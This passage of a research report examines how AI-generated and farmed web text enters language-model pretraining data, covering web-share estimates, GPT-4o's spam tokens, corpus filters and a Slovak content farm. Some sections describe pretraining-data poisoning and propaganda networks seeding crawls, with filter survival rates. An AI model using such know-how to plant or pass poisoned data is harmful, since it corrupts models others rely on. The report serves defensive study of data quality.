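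Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the 35% figure covers a minority of pages that may not be typical. Pew Research Center also found that the detector flagged about 1% of pages published before ChatGPT's release, presumably nearly all by mistake.

Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors. If a detector catches a share *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, and the true AI share is *p*, it will flag a share *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all pages, so *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). Their statistical model makes this correction separately for different languages, text lengths and kinds of domain, and includes the uncertainty about *s* and *f* in the result. It estimates *f* from pages archived before 2022, when almost any flag was an error, and *s* from collections of text whose origin is known.

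The correction made a large difference for pages that mixed English with another language. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of old pages of this kind as AI-written, compared with 4.5% of old pages in English alone. Without the correction, the count would have falsely shown a lot of AI writing on bilingual sites in 2019.

The sample has 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 71 archives between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last archive, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% among pages only in English and 17.0% among pages with no English. It was 11.6% on the most central domains and 27.5% on the least central, and the difference remained after the team adjusted for language, page length and type of domain. Common Crawl prioritizes well-linked domains, so its AI share is somewhat lower than it would otherwise be.

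The 24% estimate depends on how often the detectors miss AI text, which is hard to measure on the open web. In tests, Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text but only 36% of the non-English text, and the non-English test material came from 2023 models. The team also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on the English pages, but estimated with their model that it could barely tell AI pages from human ones there. The 24% therefore relies mostly on one detector and its test results.

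Two other studies looked only at new material. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites as they first appeared in the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran a commercial version of Pangram on the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Their text was also much more cheerful, with an average sentiment score of 0.70 against 0.34 for the rest, which could affect the attitudes a model learns from it.

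Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averages the results of three commercial AI detectors. About half of the articles published in early 2026 were mainly AI-generated. Graphite is a marketing agency whose clients care about this question, but its error checks are sensible, and each detector wrongly flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated.

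The study closest to measuring farmed content, *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), classifies whole websites. It extends the team's earlier work on Bing results. He and Govindan ran the detector Binoculars on 15 pages from each site and trained a classifier on the spread of the scores, so that errors on single pages would tend to cancel out. In tests, it mislabelled 0.12% of human-written sites. One of these hosts the Bible, which appears so often in training data that its wording looks predictable to a detector. Of the Common Crawl sites from January to July 2026, 20.9% consisted mostly of AI-generated text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The true share is probably higher, because Binoculars misses text from the newest models.

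| Study | What it counted | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived websites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% |
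| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, averaged | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with at least 15 pages of prose, January to July 2026 | Binoculars | 20.9% |

### Why the numbers differ

The figures differ mainly because a crawl collects old pages along with new ones, and a page from 2015 can't contain text from ChatGPT unless someone has rewritten it. Pew's two figures would be consistent if about 29% of English pages dated from after ChatGPT's release, since 35% of 29% is 10%. Graphite's figure is higher still because it leaves out forums, shop pages and club websites and covers only articles and lists, the formats that marketers and content farms produce most.

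Pew's 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues give for English pages both describe whole archives from the same summer, and both rely on Open Pangram, so age can't explain the gap. The correction for errors explains a little of it, since with *q* = 10%, *f* = 1% and *s* = 72%, the formula raises Pew's figure to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also leave out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which are about 42% of what Common Crawl fetches. If those short pages contained no detectable AI text, dropping them would raise the 13% to about 22%.

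The rest of the gap may come from how each team prepared the text and where it set the threshold. Pew used Common Crawl's own text files, which keep menus and notices, whereas Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first. A human-written menu around an AI-written article could lower the page's score below the threshold. Neither team tested this explanation, so it is a guess. Still, a threefold gap with the same detector is a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

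The studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages has risen faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 over the previous two years. A constant AI share of new articles would still raise the overall share as new pages replace old ones, but it wouldn't speed up the rise. Perhaps AI text has been spreading to pages that Graphite excludes, such as product descriptions and company home pages.

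None of these figures measures the share of farmed content, which only partly overlaps with AI-generated text. AI text is most common among the least central domains in the Visokay sample, but these include sites unlikely to be content farms, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

The farmed share depends on how much AI-generated text is farmed and how much human text is, and nobody has measured either. Assuming 24% of pages are AI-generated, the total would be about 16% if half of the AI pages and 5% of the human pages were farmed. If the proportions were 10% and 1%, it would be about 3%. Both pairs of guesses are consistent with the table.

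He and Govindan offer some evidence about the first number. Many of the AI-dominated sites share an owner. They sell goods and services more often than other sites do, and fewer of them are personal or belong to an organisation. They also do less to keep visitors, for example through subscriptions, and seem to earn their money from one-off visits. That fits a farm that depends on search traffic, but also an ordinary small shop. Their method could be a good starting point for actually counting farms, because common ownership and dependence on one-off visits are signs of purpose that a page's text doesn't contain.

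### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. Like state media, it isn't farmed content, but it is a useful comparison because it publishes in bulk at little cost and researchers have counted its pages in a crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

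DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's robots.txt file, which directs crawlers to a sitemap of its articles. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models. The file is weak evidence of that intent, since any site that wants visitors from Google would also direct crawlers to a sitemap.

The growth is large, but the total is small. Forty thousand pages would be less than 0.002% of a single monthly archive. The sitemap grew much faster than the number of archived pages, so the crawler took only some of the pages available. Those pages could still matter on a narrow topic that few other sites cover.

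It is unknown whether any model has learned from the network's articles. DFRLab tested for memorised text by giving a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the team tested older propaganda instead. The model completed an article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023, though copies elsewhere on the web could also explain the result.

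The same test failed on Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them, but models memorise only a small part of their training data, so the failure doesn't prove the pages were absent. DFRLab's statement that propaganda has already compromised training data is reasonable for the RT article but premature for the Pravda network.

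Some farmed sites are left out of web crawls by accident. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built many of its sites so that the text appears only after a browser runs the page's JavaScript. Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, and its archive held no article text for the pages that DFRLab checked. A content farm built the same way would add nothing to a text corpus built from Common Crawl, however many articles it published.

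### What a model's vocabulary reveals

OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, but it publishes its models' vocabularies, the lists of tokens they split text into. A program builds each list from a large sample of text, so the list contains traces of that sample.

The usual method is byte-pair encoding. The program starts with single bytes, which for English are single letters, and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then counts again and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. In a sample that contains "slot" ten times, "slow" four times and "lot" three times, the pair "l" and "o" occurs in all 17 words, so the program merges it first.

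| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + o | 17 | lo |
| 2 | s + lo | 14 | slo |
| 3 | slo + t | 10 | slot |

After three merges, "slot" is a single token, while "slow" still takes two. The program doesn't track whether a word came from a dictionary or a casino's home page. In Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, a whole phrase can merge into a single token. The program numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so a low number generally means a frequent string.

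Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's vocabulary in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. The vocabulary has more than 1,600 tokens of three or more Chinese characters, and a panel of six experts labelled 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted. Of these, 459 referred to online gambling and 219 to pornography. The rest came from video sites and unofficial online games or were odd phrases such as "leave something for the master".

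The panel's definition broadly covers undesirable, uncommon and useless phrases, including some that an honest site might use, such as "free video" and "watch online". Even so, seven in eight of the labelled tokens relate to gambling or pornography. The team found 48 polluted tokens in the vocabulary of the Chinese model Qwen and 17 in DeepSeek's, fewer than in GPT-4o's, though both have far more long Chinese tokens. Pages that repeat search terms in bulk would be expected to produce such tokens, so this is some of the most direct evidence that farmed text reached a leading developer.

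Zhang and colleagues then tried to estimate how much of it there was. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in ordinary language is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and the team expected a token's frequency to fall with its number in a similar way. They built vocabularies from open corpora, where they could count everything, and fitted the relation *F* = *A* × *i*^*b*, where *F* is a token's frequency, *i* is its number and *b* is negative. This relation is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Because real tokens scatter widely around the middle line, they also fitted two outer lines to give a range.

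The method was checked on the Chinese text in mC4, an open web corpus. From vocabulary alone, it estimated that 3.13% of the text was polluted, while a manual count gave 2.14%. The estimate was the right order of magnitude but nearly 50% too high, and the method was less accurate at dividing the total among gambling, pornography and other categories.

For GPT-4o they concentrated on the Chinese name of one Japanese adult-film performer, which is token number 185,946. They estimated in two steps:

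- From the token's number, the fitted line puts the name itself at 0.000085% of the Chinese training text.
- On Common Crawl pages that mention the performer, the name is about one part in 5,900 of the text, so the pages as a whole would make up 0.5%.

The team tested the estimate by adding such pages to the Pile, an open and mostly English corpus, at a rate of 0.5% and building a new vocabulary. The name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o, and other rates gave clearly different numbers. This shows that a rate of 0.5% can produce the observed vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that such pages make up 0.5% of the Chinese data, since the Pile has a very different mix of languages from whatever data OpenAI used.

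One of the paper's more striking comparisons probably doesn't hold up. Zhang and colleagues say that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", which is token 188,633. The two numbers differ by just 1.4%, so the fitted line should give them similar frequencies. The formula also multiplies each frequency by the token's length, and the name has five characters to the greeting's two. Most of the 2.6 therefore seems to come from length, and the two strings may have been about equally common. (That would still be remarkable for a greeting and a film performer.)

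Repetition can also mislead. One ordinary news page in mC4 contains the name of a gambling game 67 times, packed in at the top and bottom. Byte-pair encoding counts all 67, so a few heavily stuffed pages can push a phrase into the vocabulary.

The larger problem is that OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from a different sample than the one it trained the model on. A developer has to settle the vocabulary before pretraining starts, and could build it from a rough sample of the web, then filter the training data much more carefully. The model would then have tokens for phrases that were rare in its training data.

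GPT-4o behaves as if something like this happened. It correctly explained 88.0% of normal long Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of the polluted ones. When asked to repeat a token, it correctly repeated 96.0% of the normal ones and 54.2% of the polluted ones. A model trained on huge numbers of pages about a gambling game should at least be able to repeat the game's name.

Zhang and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that the pages were present in pretraining but absent from post-training. They point out that a model given one polluted token tends to answer with others, as if it had learned that they go together. That is some evidence that the model saw them in context, but a model might also confuse these tokens because it had seen too little of any of them to tell them apart.

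The vocabulary is strong evidence that OpenAI's sample contained a lot of Chinese spam, but much weaker evidence of how much spam the model trained on. If OpenAI filtered out some of the spam before training, the 0.5% figure is too high for the training data. The figure also applies only to the time when the sample was collected. GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight models use the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, so they would have these 773 tokens even if their own training data contained no gambling pages.

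## What quality filters remove and what they let through

The gambling and pornography pages that shaped GPT-4o's vocabulary may never have reached its training data, because developers filter crawled pages before training on them. Several open projects publish their filters, including the exact thresholds. Apart from lists of known bad sites, the standard filters check a page's language, the shape of its lines or its resemblance to some trusted text. These checks aren't designed to find farmed content, so they remove a farmed page only if it fails one of them.

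RefinedWeb, an English corpus made for the Falcon language models, shows how much each filtering stage removes. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) first drop pages from 4.6 million blocklisted domains and pages with suspicious words in their addresses. This removes many pornography, gambling and fraud sites before any program reads the text. The address check and language identification together leave 48% of the documents. Format rules reduce that to 23%, and deduplication to a little over 10%. Blocklists can also remove honest sites. The team found popular blogging platforms on commonly used lists.

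### Language identification

RefinedWeb's language classifier scores each page for 176 languages by comparing short runs of characters with patterns it learned from Wikipedia. The pipeline drops any page whose best score is below 0.65. These pages usually contain no natural text, so this step also removes some of the crudest spam.

A single threshold works badly across many languages, because the classifier's confidence scores are much higher for some than for others. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) therefore set a separate threshold for each language in *FineWeb2*, a corpus of more than 1,000 languages from the AI company Hugging Face. They take the median score of all pages in a language and subtract one standard deviation, then raise any result below 0.3 to 0.3 and lower any result above 0.9 to 0.9. For example, a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give a threshold of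 0.75. In their tests, thresholds above 0.8 worked best for Arabic and Russian, while the best threshold for Swahili was around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages.

A high score means only that the text's spelling patterns fit the language. An honest article, a content-farm article and a random shuffle of their sentences could all score close to 1.

### Rules on length, symbols and repetition

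Most open pipelines borrow their rules from MassiveText, the dataset that DeepMind built for its Gopher model in 2021. Like Olmo 3's rules, these cover length, symbols and repetition. They also require each page to contain at least two stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of". RefinedWeb adopted these rules because a significant fraction of web pages are machine-generated spam, mostly lists of keywords, boilerplate and strings of special characters.

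Another widely copied set of rules comes from C4, a corpus that Google released in 2019. C4 keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark, and it drops any page that contains a curly bracket or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested these rules one at a time for FineWeb, Hugging Face's English corpus. They trained small models on filtered and unfiltered text and compared the models' scores on standard tests. The punctuation rule helped most, but it deleted about 30% of the text.

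The team therefore looked for gentler rules. They took a better and a worse version of the same old crawl, measured more than 50 properties of the pages, and set thresholds where pages from the worse version were overrepresented. Three rules did well enough to keep:

| FineWeb removes a page if | Share of tokens removed |
|---|---|
| at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14% |
| at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47% |
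| at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.73% |

Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. A keyword page with 50 lines such as "cheap flights Leeds" fails two of the rules, because all its lines are short and none ends in punctuation. A $15 article on how to find cheap flights to Leeds has ordinary paragraphs and would pass all three.

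The same rules can discard legitimate pages with an unusual layout. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several pipelines and ran them on 2,000 pages of real technical documentation. C4's pipeline kept 55.3% of the pages and FineWeb's kept 0.3%. Many pages failed a MassiveText rule that most words must contain a letter, which pages full of numbers and code can easily break.

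C4's pipeline kept 15.3% of 1,904 unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, and FineWeb's kept 8.7%. Language accounts for most of the loss, since 28.1% of the pages were in English. C4 kept roughly half of the English pages, and FineWeb kept a little under a third.

### Deduplication

Deduplication works well on farms that fill in a template. RefinedWeb's builders found that MinHash, a deduplication method, excels at catching templated pages, including search-engine filler text repeated across many sites. Suppose a farm copies a 300-word page about plumbers and changes the town's name in five places. The page has 296 runs of five words, and the changes break 25 of them. The two versions share 271 of 321 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.84. MinHash with the usual 14 groups of 8 fingerprints would match them about 98% of the time.

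Farmed pages that don't resemble one another get through deduplication, and removing more duplicates can raise their share of the corpus. The FineWeb team deduplicated 96 crawls together, starting with the newest, and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. They then trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained from a 2013 crawl and another on text removed from it. The model trained on the removed text did better. The team also found more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords in the remaining text than in the removed text.

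Deduplicating across crawls can increase the share of keyword pages in a corpus because a good article often stays online for years. If one article appears in 50 crawls, and each crawl also contains a different keyword page, the corpus starts with 50 copies of the article and 50 keyword pages. Deduplication leaves one copy of the article and all 50 keyword pages. Penedo and colleagues therefore deduplicated each crawl separately in the final version of FineWeb.

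FineWeb2 deduplicates across crawls, but it records how many copies each page had and later repeats some pages in the training data. In most of the languages checked, its filtering rules removed an above-average share of pages with no copies and of pages with huge numbers of copies. It repeats pages from the best groups, those with a moderate number of copies, up to ten times, and includes pages from the worst groups once. This usually reduces the share of the training data that comes from a farm whose pages are all different, but it doesn't remove those pages.

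### Perplexity against a reference text

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each word. Pretraining lowers this same average. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. To build a filter, developers train a small model on text they trust, often Wikipedia, and discard pages with high perplexity.

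Lists of search terms tend to score badly on perplexity filters, because the words follow one another in unlikely orders. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA combined a perplexity filter with the usual rules. A model trained on raw text averaged 57.18% on a set of standard tests. Deduplication raised this to 58.93%, and the filters then raised it by less, to 59.50%.

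A polite advert can have low perplexity. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking KenLM*, give the example of a page promoting online roulette, which passed a filter trained on research papers and textbooks. They added a second model trained on about 780,000 spam messages and a million Twitter posts. A page gets a better (lower) score if the first model predicts it easily and the second predicts it poorly. The score is 0.7*g* − 0.3*b*, where *g* and *b* are the page's perplexities under the first and second models, measured in standard deviations from the average.

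Suppose the roulette page has *g* = −0.2, slightly better than average, and *b* = −1.5, because it reads like spam. Its score is −0.14 + 0.45 = 0.31, which is worse than average. A textbook page with *g* = −0.8 and *b* = 0.5 scores −0.71. The first model alone would have rated both pages better than average.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 211 million web pages, keeping first the best 30% and then the best 60%. They measured recall, the share of pages with a high educational score that the filter kept, averaged over the two cut-offs. The spam-trained model raised recall from 81.27% to 89.19%, and the cost of scoring all the pages rose from $1.42 to $2.50.

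These percentages measure how many educational pages the filter kept. The test did not measure how much spam it caught. A model trained on Twitter posts without any spam did nearly as well, with a recall of 88.91%, so much of the gain may come from recognising informal writing. The new filter also removed a chatty personal anecdote, which might be a better record of how people behave than a textbook. The team did not train a language model on the filtered text, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

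### WebText and learned classifiers

Before it used classifiers to filter web pages for quality, OpenAI used Reddit votes. WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2, included only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). This filter excludes any content farm that nobody on Reddit links to, which is probably most of them, but it lets in clickbait that a few readers enjoyed.

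WebText used engagement as a sign of quality. A vote is closer to approval than a click is, but people also vote for posts for being funny or outrageous, and the threshold of three votes was low. The rule also influenced the training data for GPT-3, because OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise text like WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used it to filter Common Crawl.

Reddit votes also helped train one of the most successful recent filters, the DataComp-LM (DCLM) classifier. DCLM is a project in which researchers compare ways of filtering the same 240 trillion tokens. Some of the classifier's examples of good text were high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations, as *GneissWeb* (2025) describes. The rest came from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers.

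This simple classifier turns each word and each pair of neighbouring words into numbers, averages them over the page, and estimates how likely the page is to belong with the good examples. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with several alternatives, including one that asked a language model whether each page was helpful, and the classifier did best. Models trained on the filtered text scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, depending on the details of the filter. Human judgments of quality were of limited use for finding good training text.

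This kind of classifier should reject lists of keywords because they look nothing like a Reddit explanation. But it may accept a farmed article on unblocking a sink, because its short, friendly sentences resemble those in a Reddit explanation.

FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, defines quality differently, as educational value. The language model Llama 3 rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on this measure, with a focus on school-level knowledge. A small classifier then learned to imitate the ratings, and FineWeb-Edu kept every page that the classifier scored 3 or higher. This reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion and took 6,000 hours of processing on high-end GPUs. A small test model's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33% to 37%.

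The rating probably removes much farmed text, along with most other writing that isn't educational, but it might not remove a content farm's article on why leaves change colour. FineWeb's builders chose the threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance of scores on academic tests, which don't measure whether a model has a realistic picture of people.

Classifiers of this kind also make ordinary classification errors. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) again trained a classifier to imitate a Llama model, this time to sort French and English pages into low, medium and high quality. Of 1,462 pages that Llama had rated low, the classifier put 463 in the medium group and 77 in the high group. A filter that kept only the high group would let through about 5% of these pages, and one that also kept the medium group would let through 37%.

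Well-written machine text is even harder to filter out. Zhang and colleagues found that learned classifiers can score some machine-made text higher than genuine web pages, even when the text is full of errors, possibly because it reads like technical documentation, which resembles teaching material. A classifier that scores style cannot check whether anyone wanted a page or whether its content is true.

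Even a full pipeline may do little to separate planted text from ordinary text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated web pages with planted comments and ran them through the filters behind Olmo 3's corpus. The rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Overall, 5.5% of the pages survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. The pipeline removed most pages of both kinds, mainly for reasons unrelated to the planted text.

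### A content farm in Slovak FineWeb2

The clearest case of a farm getting past these filters is in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26,470,482 documents from 96 crawls between 2013 and 2024. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave an AI agent read-only access to these documents and asked it to find systematic defects. The agent could run unlimited counts over the whole corpus but could open only 300 documents. The instructions didn't mention content farms or any other particular defect. The agent found the same farm in each of three separate runs.

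The farm consisted of 1,408,437 documents on 2,851 subdomains of Google's free Firebase hosting service. Many subdomains had names built from phrases such as "how to get rich" and "buy gold". The pages mixed scraps of financial definitions, news and unrelated questions and answers, and sometimes changed language halfway through.

These documents made up 5.32% of the Slovak corpus. They averaged 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the whole corpus, so they supplied 12.3% of its words. Because a language model trains on every token, the share of words is the better guide to how much of the training text came from the farm.

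The farm was almost absent from crawls before 2022. It peaked in the early 2023 crawl at 38.7% of the Slovak documents that passed the filters, then fell to 0.39% by the last crawl. Its share was already well above its average in a crawl from around October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the farm is unlikely to have started with ChatGPT.

Each filter missed the farm for a different reason:

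- The language classifier gave the documents an average score of 0.98, far above the Slovak threshold of 0.667. The words were mostly Slovak, and the classifier doesn't check whether the sentences belong together.
- Deduplication groups near-copies and records the size of each group. The farm's average group size was 1.00, meaning that almost every document was in a group of its own. The pages were of the same kind, but they shared too few five-word runs to match.
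- The format rules look for pages that don't resemble prose, such as lists and repeated lines. These pages were long and had enough ordinary text to pass.

Stricter settings would have raised the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3% to about 8.6%. Šuppa and colleagues tried requiring a language score of at least 0.9, a group size of at most two, and agreement from three other language classifiers that the page was Slovak. These settings kept 86.6% of the farm's documents and 52.0% of everything else, because genuine Slovak pages are more likely to have copies elsewhere or to contain some Czech.

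The count of 1.4 million covers everything on the two Firebase domains, and some of those pages may be good. A native speaker labelled 19 of them without knowing where they came from and judged 74% to be defective (junk or not in Slovak), compared with 8% in a random sample of 25 documents from the whole corpus. Because 19 pages is a small sample, the true rate for the Firebase pages could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 88%, or between about 720,000 and 1.24 million defective documents. Only one person labelled the pages, so it is also unclear how far another Slovak speaker would agree.

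Whether a second suspected farm counts as defective depends on the definition of a defect. In one run, the agent found 73,835 documents that seemed to be health and lifestyle articles machine-translated from Russian and published across hundreds of unrelated domains. The annotator judged only 1 of 14 defective, because most were readable Slovak. Twelve of those labels came before the researchers clarified that a fluent page still counts as junk if it exists only to carry links, keywords or advertising. The study therefore didn't confirm this finding. If the agent was right about where the articles came from, though, both the filters and a careful human reader would usually keep this farmed text.

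### English and smaller languages

The Firebase farm contained about 1.4 billion words. The same number of English words would be about 0.01% of FineWeb and would hardly have mattered, but a farm that size can make up an eighth of the data in another language.

English text also goes through more kinds of filters. Dolma, in the table below, is an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, which later built Olmo 3.

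| Corpus | Languages | Format rules | Deduplication | Learned quality classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | English | MassiveText rules and removal of stray lines | Near-copies and repeated passages | None |
| Dolma, web portion | English | MassiveText and C4 rules | Repeated addresses, documents and paragraphs | For toxic text only |
| FineWeb | English | MassiveText rules, most C4 rules and three new ones | Near-copies within each crawl | None, but FineWeb-Edu adds one |
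| DCLM-Baseline | English | RefinedWeb's rules | Near-copies of documents and paragraphs | Trained on Reddit explanations and AI instructions |
| FineWeb2 | More than 1,000, without English | FineWeb's rules, adjusted for each language | Near-copies across all crawls | None |

FineWeb2 adjusts its rules automatically because it covers too many languages to tune them by hand. For some rules, it sets the threshold at the point that would remove 10% of the language's Wikipedia. For others, it removes the same share of the reference text as the English rule removes in English. These methods adapt to how a language is normally written, but they use no information about what spam in that language looks like. Penedo and colleagues tested the methods by training 207 small models in nine languages, which did not include Slovak.

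The pipeline has one extra filter for smaller languages, which checks for words that are common in the language and rare in others. It applies only to languages where more than 10% of the documents contain none of these words, about a third of the total. Slovak fell below that threshold, so the filter wasn't applied to it. The filter is meant to catch text in the wrong language, so it probably wouldn't have caught a content farm full of Slovak words.

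For the smallest languages, the problem is a narrow range of sources. In 70% of FineWeb2's collections, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. That leaves little room for farmed text, and these languages offer little advertising money to attract it. The languages most at risk may be mid-sized ones such as Slovak, which have enough readers to attract content farms but few people checking the data.

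More attention to one language does help. Godey and colleagues started with 5.8 trillion tokens of French web text. FineWeb's rules with French stopwords cut this to 3.5 trillion, and deduplication cut it to 822 billion. They then combined their quality classifier with perplexity scores and kept about 715 billion. French pages faced two kinds of filter that the Slovak pages in FineWeb2 did not, though nobody has measured how many farms those filters caught.

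A learned classifier can fail completely without good training examples in the right language. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compares three classifiers for Arabic, using pages that people had labelled as high or low quality. On one set of pages, two of the classifiers had high accuracy but identified none of the high-quality pages. This can happen when most of the pages are low quality, because a classifier that rejects everything will usually be right. The third classifier did well on a balanced sample, so the problem was the choice of training examples, not the Arabic language.

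### Repeatable tests for a corpus

After the Slovak audit, Šuppa and colleagues turned each finding into a test that anyone can run on a later version of the corpus. Each test contains a rule for selecting suspicious documents, the share of the corpus that the rule selects now, and a limit on that share for later versions. The Firebase test selects every document on the two hosting domains. It fails if their share exceeds about 6.4% of the corpus, which is 1.2 times the current share.

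The tests are fast because they use information recorded during earlier processing, such as each document's address and language score. They run over all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds without a GPU. Classifying every document with a language model would cost between $12,309 and $90,456, depending on how the model is run, and this cost would recur with every new crawl. A small trained classifier would fall in between. At the speed of Godey and colleagues' French classifier, the Slovak corpus would take about 20 GPU hours, plus the work of making a classifier for Slovak.

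| Method | Cost for the Slovak corpus |
|---|---|
| Running the finished tests | 0.7 seconds on one machine |
| One AI agent run to look for defects | $2.21 to $2.84 |
| Showing a model 300 selected documents | $1.03 to $1.22 |
| Classifying every document with a language model | $12,309 to $90,456 |

These figures exclude the time the native speaker spent labelling 255 documents across the study. That work is hard to skip, because the human labels did not support the agent's claim about the translated health articles.

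Removing every document that the seven tests select would cut 6.10% of the documents and 16.31% of the words. It would remove some good pages, including any legitimate site on Firebase. Nobody has trained models on the corpus with and without these documents, so we don't know whether removing them would improve a model.

The tests find only the kinds of farmed pages that someone has already described. If the farm moved to another host, for example, the Firebase test would miss its pages. The study measured how often the selected pages were defective, but not how many farmed pages the tests missed. There may be many, because a later run with a stronger model flagged 473,571 documents as belonging to other content farms, though no human has checked them.

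Finding a new farm still requires a person or a model to read a sample of the corpus, but the sample can be small if the farm is large. The researchers also gave a model 300 random documents and none of the agent's tools. The model found the Firebase farm, which would be expected to supply about 16 of the 300 documents, at a cost of $1.22. A sample of the same size from the early 2023 crawl alone would be expected to contain about 116 documents from the farm.

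## Whether children's video farms reach models through transcripts and video datasets

The filters described so far work on text, not on the cartoons themselves. A farmed video can affect a model trained on text alone only through words attached to the video, such as its title or a transcript. A model that also trains on video can learn from the pictures and sometimes the sound.

### What each route keeps

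In a hypothetical video titled "Elsa & Joker Go to the Dentist in Red! Learn Colors Finger Family", the Joker injects Elsa while a nursery rhyme plays.

A web crawler that visits the video's page would get only the title and perhaps part of the description, because YouTube builds most of the page with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run. A filter with a minimum length would probably drop such a short text, but the title might survive on another site, for example in a list of videos. From either page, a model could learn that Elsa, dentists and colour lessons go together, but nothing about the injection.

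Subtitles and machine transcripts keep what the characters say or sing, in this case the nursery rhyme. Khan, Qaisar and colleagues point out in *Malicious or Benign?* (2023) that subtitles leave out music and sound effects, so a detector that relies on them can approve a video full of frightening noises. An accurate transcript of a video without dialogue, like those on Webs and Tiaras, would be empty.

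Machine transcripts can also make harmless videos look inappropriate. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar, 2022) checked automatic transcripts of about 7,000 videos from popular children's channels and found errors such as "crap" for "crab". Across 2,405 Sesame Street videos, it counted 122 highly inappropriate words in Amazon's transcripts and 2 in YouTube's. A corpus filter that uses a list of banned words might therefore drop a Sesame Street transcript and keep the one from the injection video.

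The video frames do show the injection, but builders of video datasets usually cut videos into short clips, and many clips from a disturbing video are harmless on their own. Khan and colleagues collected 1,281 ten-second clips from channels they suspected and 594 from ordinary children's channels. Annotators looked for features such as screaming, violence and scary characters, and labelled 519 clips malicious. Even if all 519 came from the suspected channels, they would make up only 41% of those channels' clips.

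| Route | What it keeps of the example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | "Elsa", "dentist", "learn colors" | Everything that happens |
| Subtitles or transcript | The words of the nursery rhyme | The injection, the music and any crying |
| Video frames | The injection and Elsa's reaction | Often the sound and the rest of the story |

### YouTube material in known training sets

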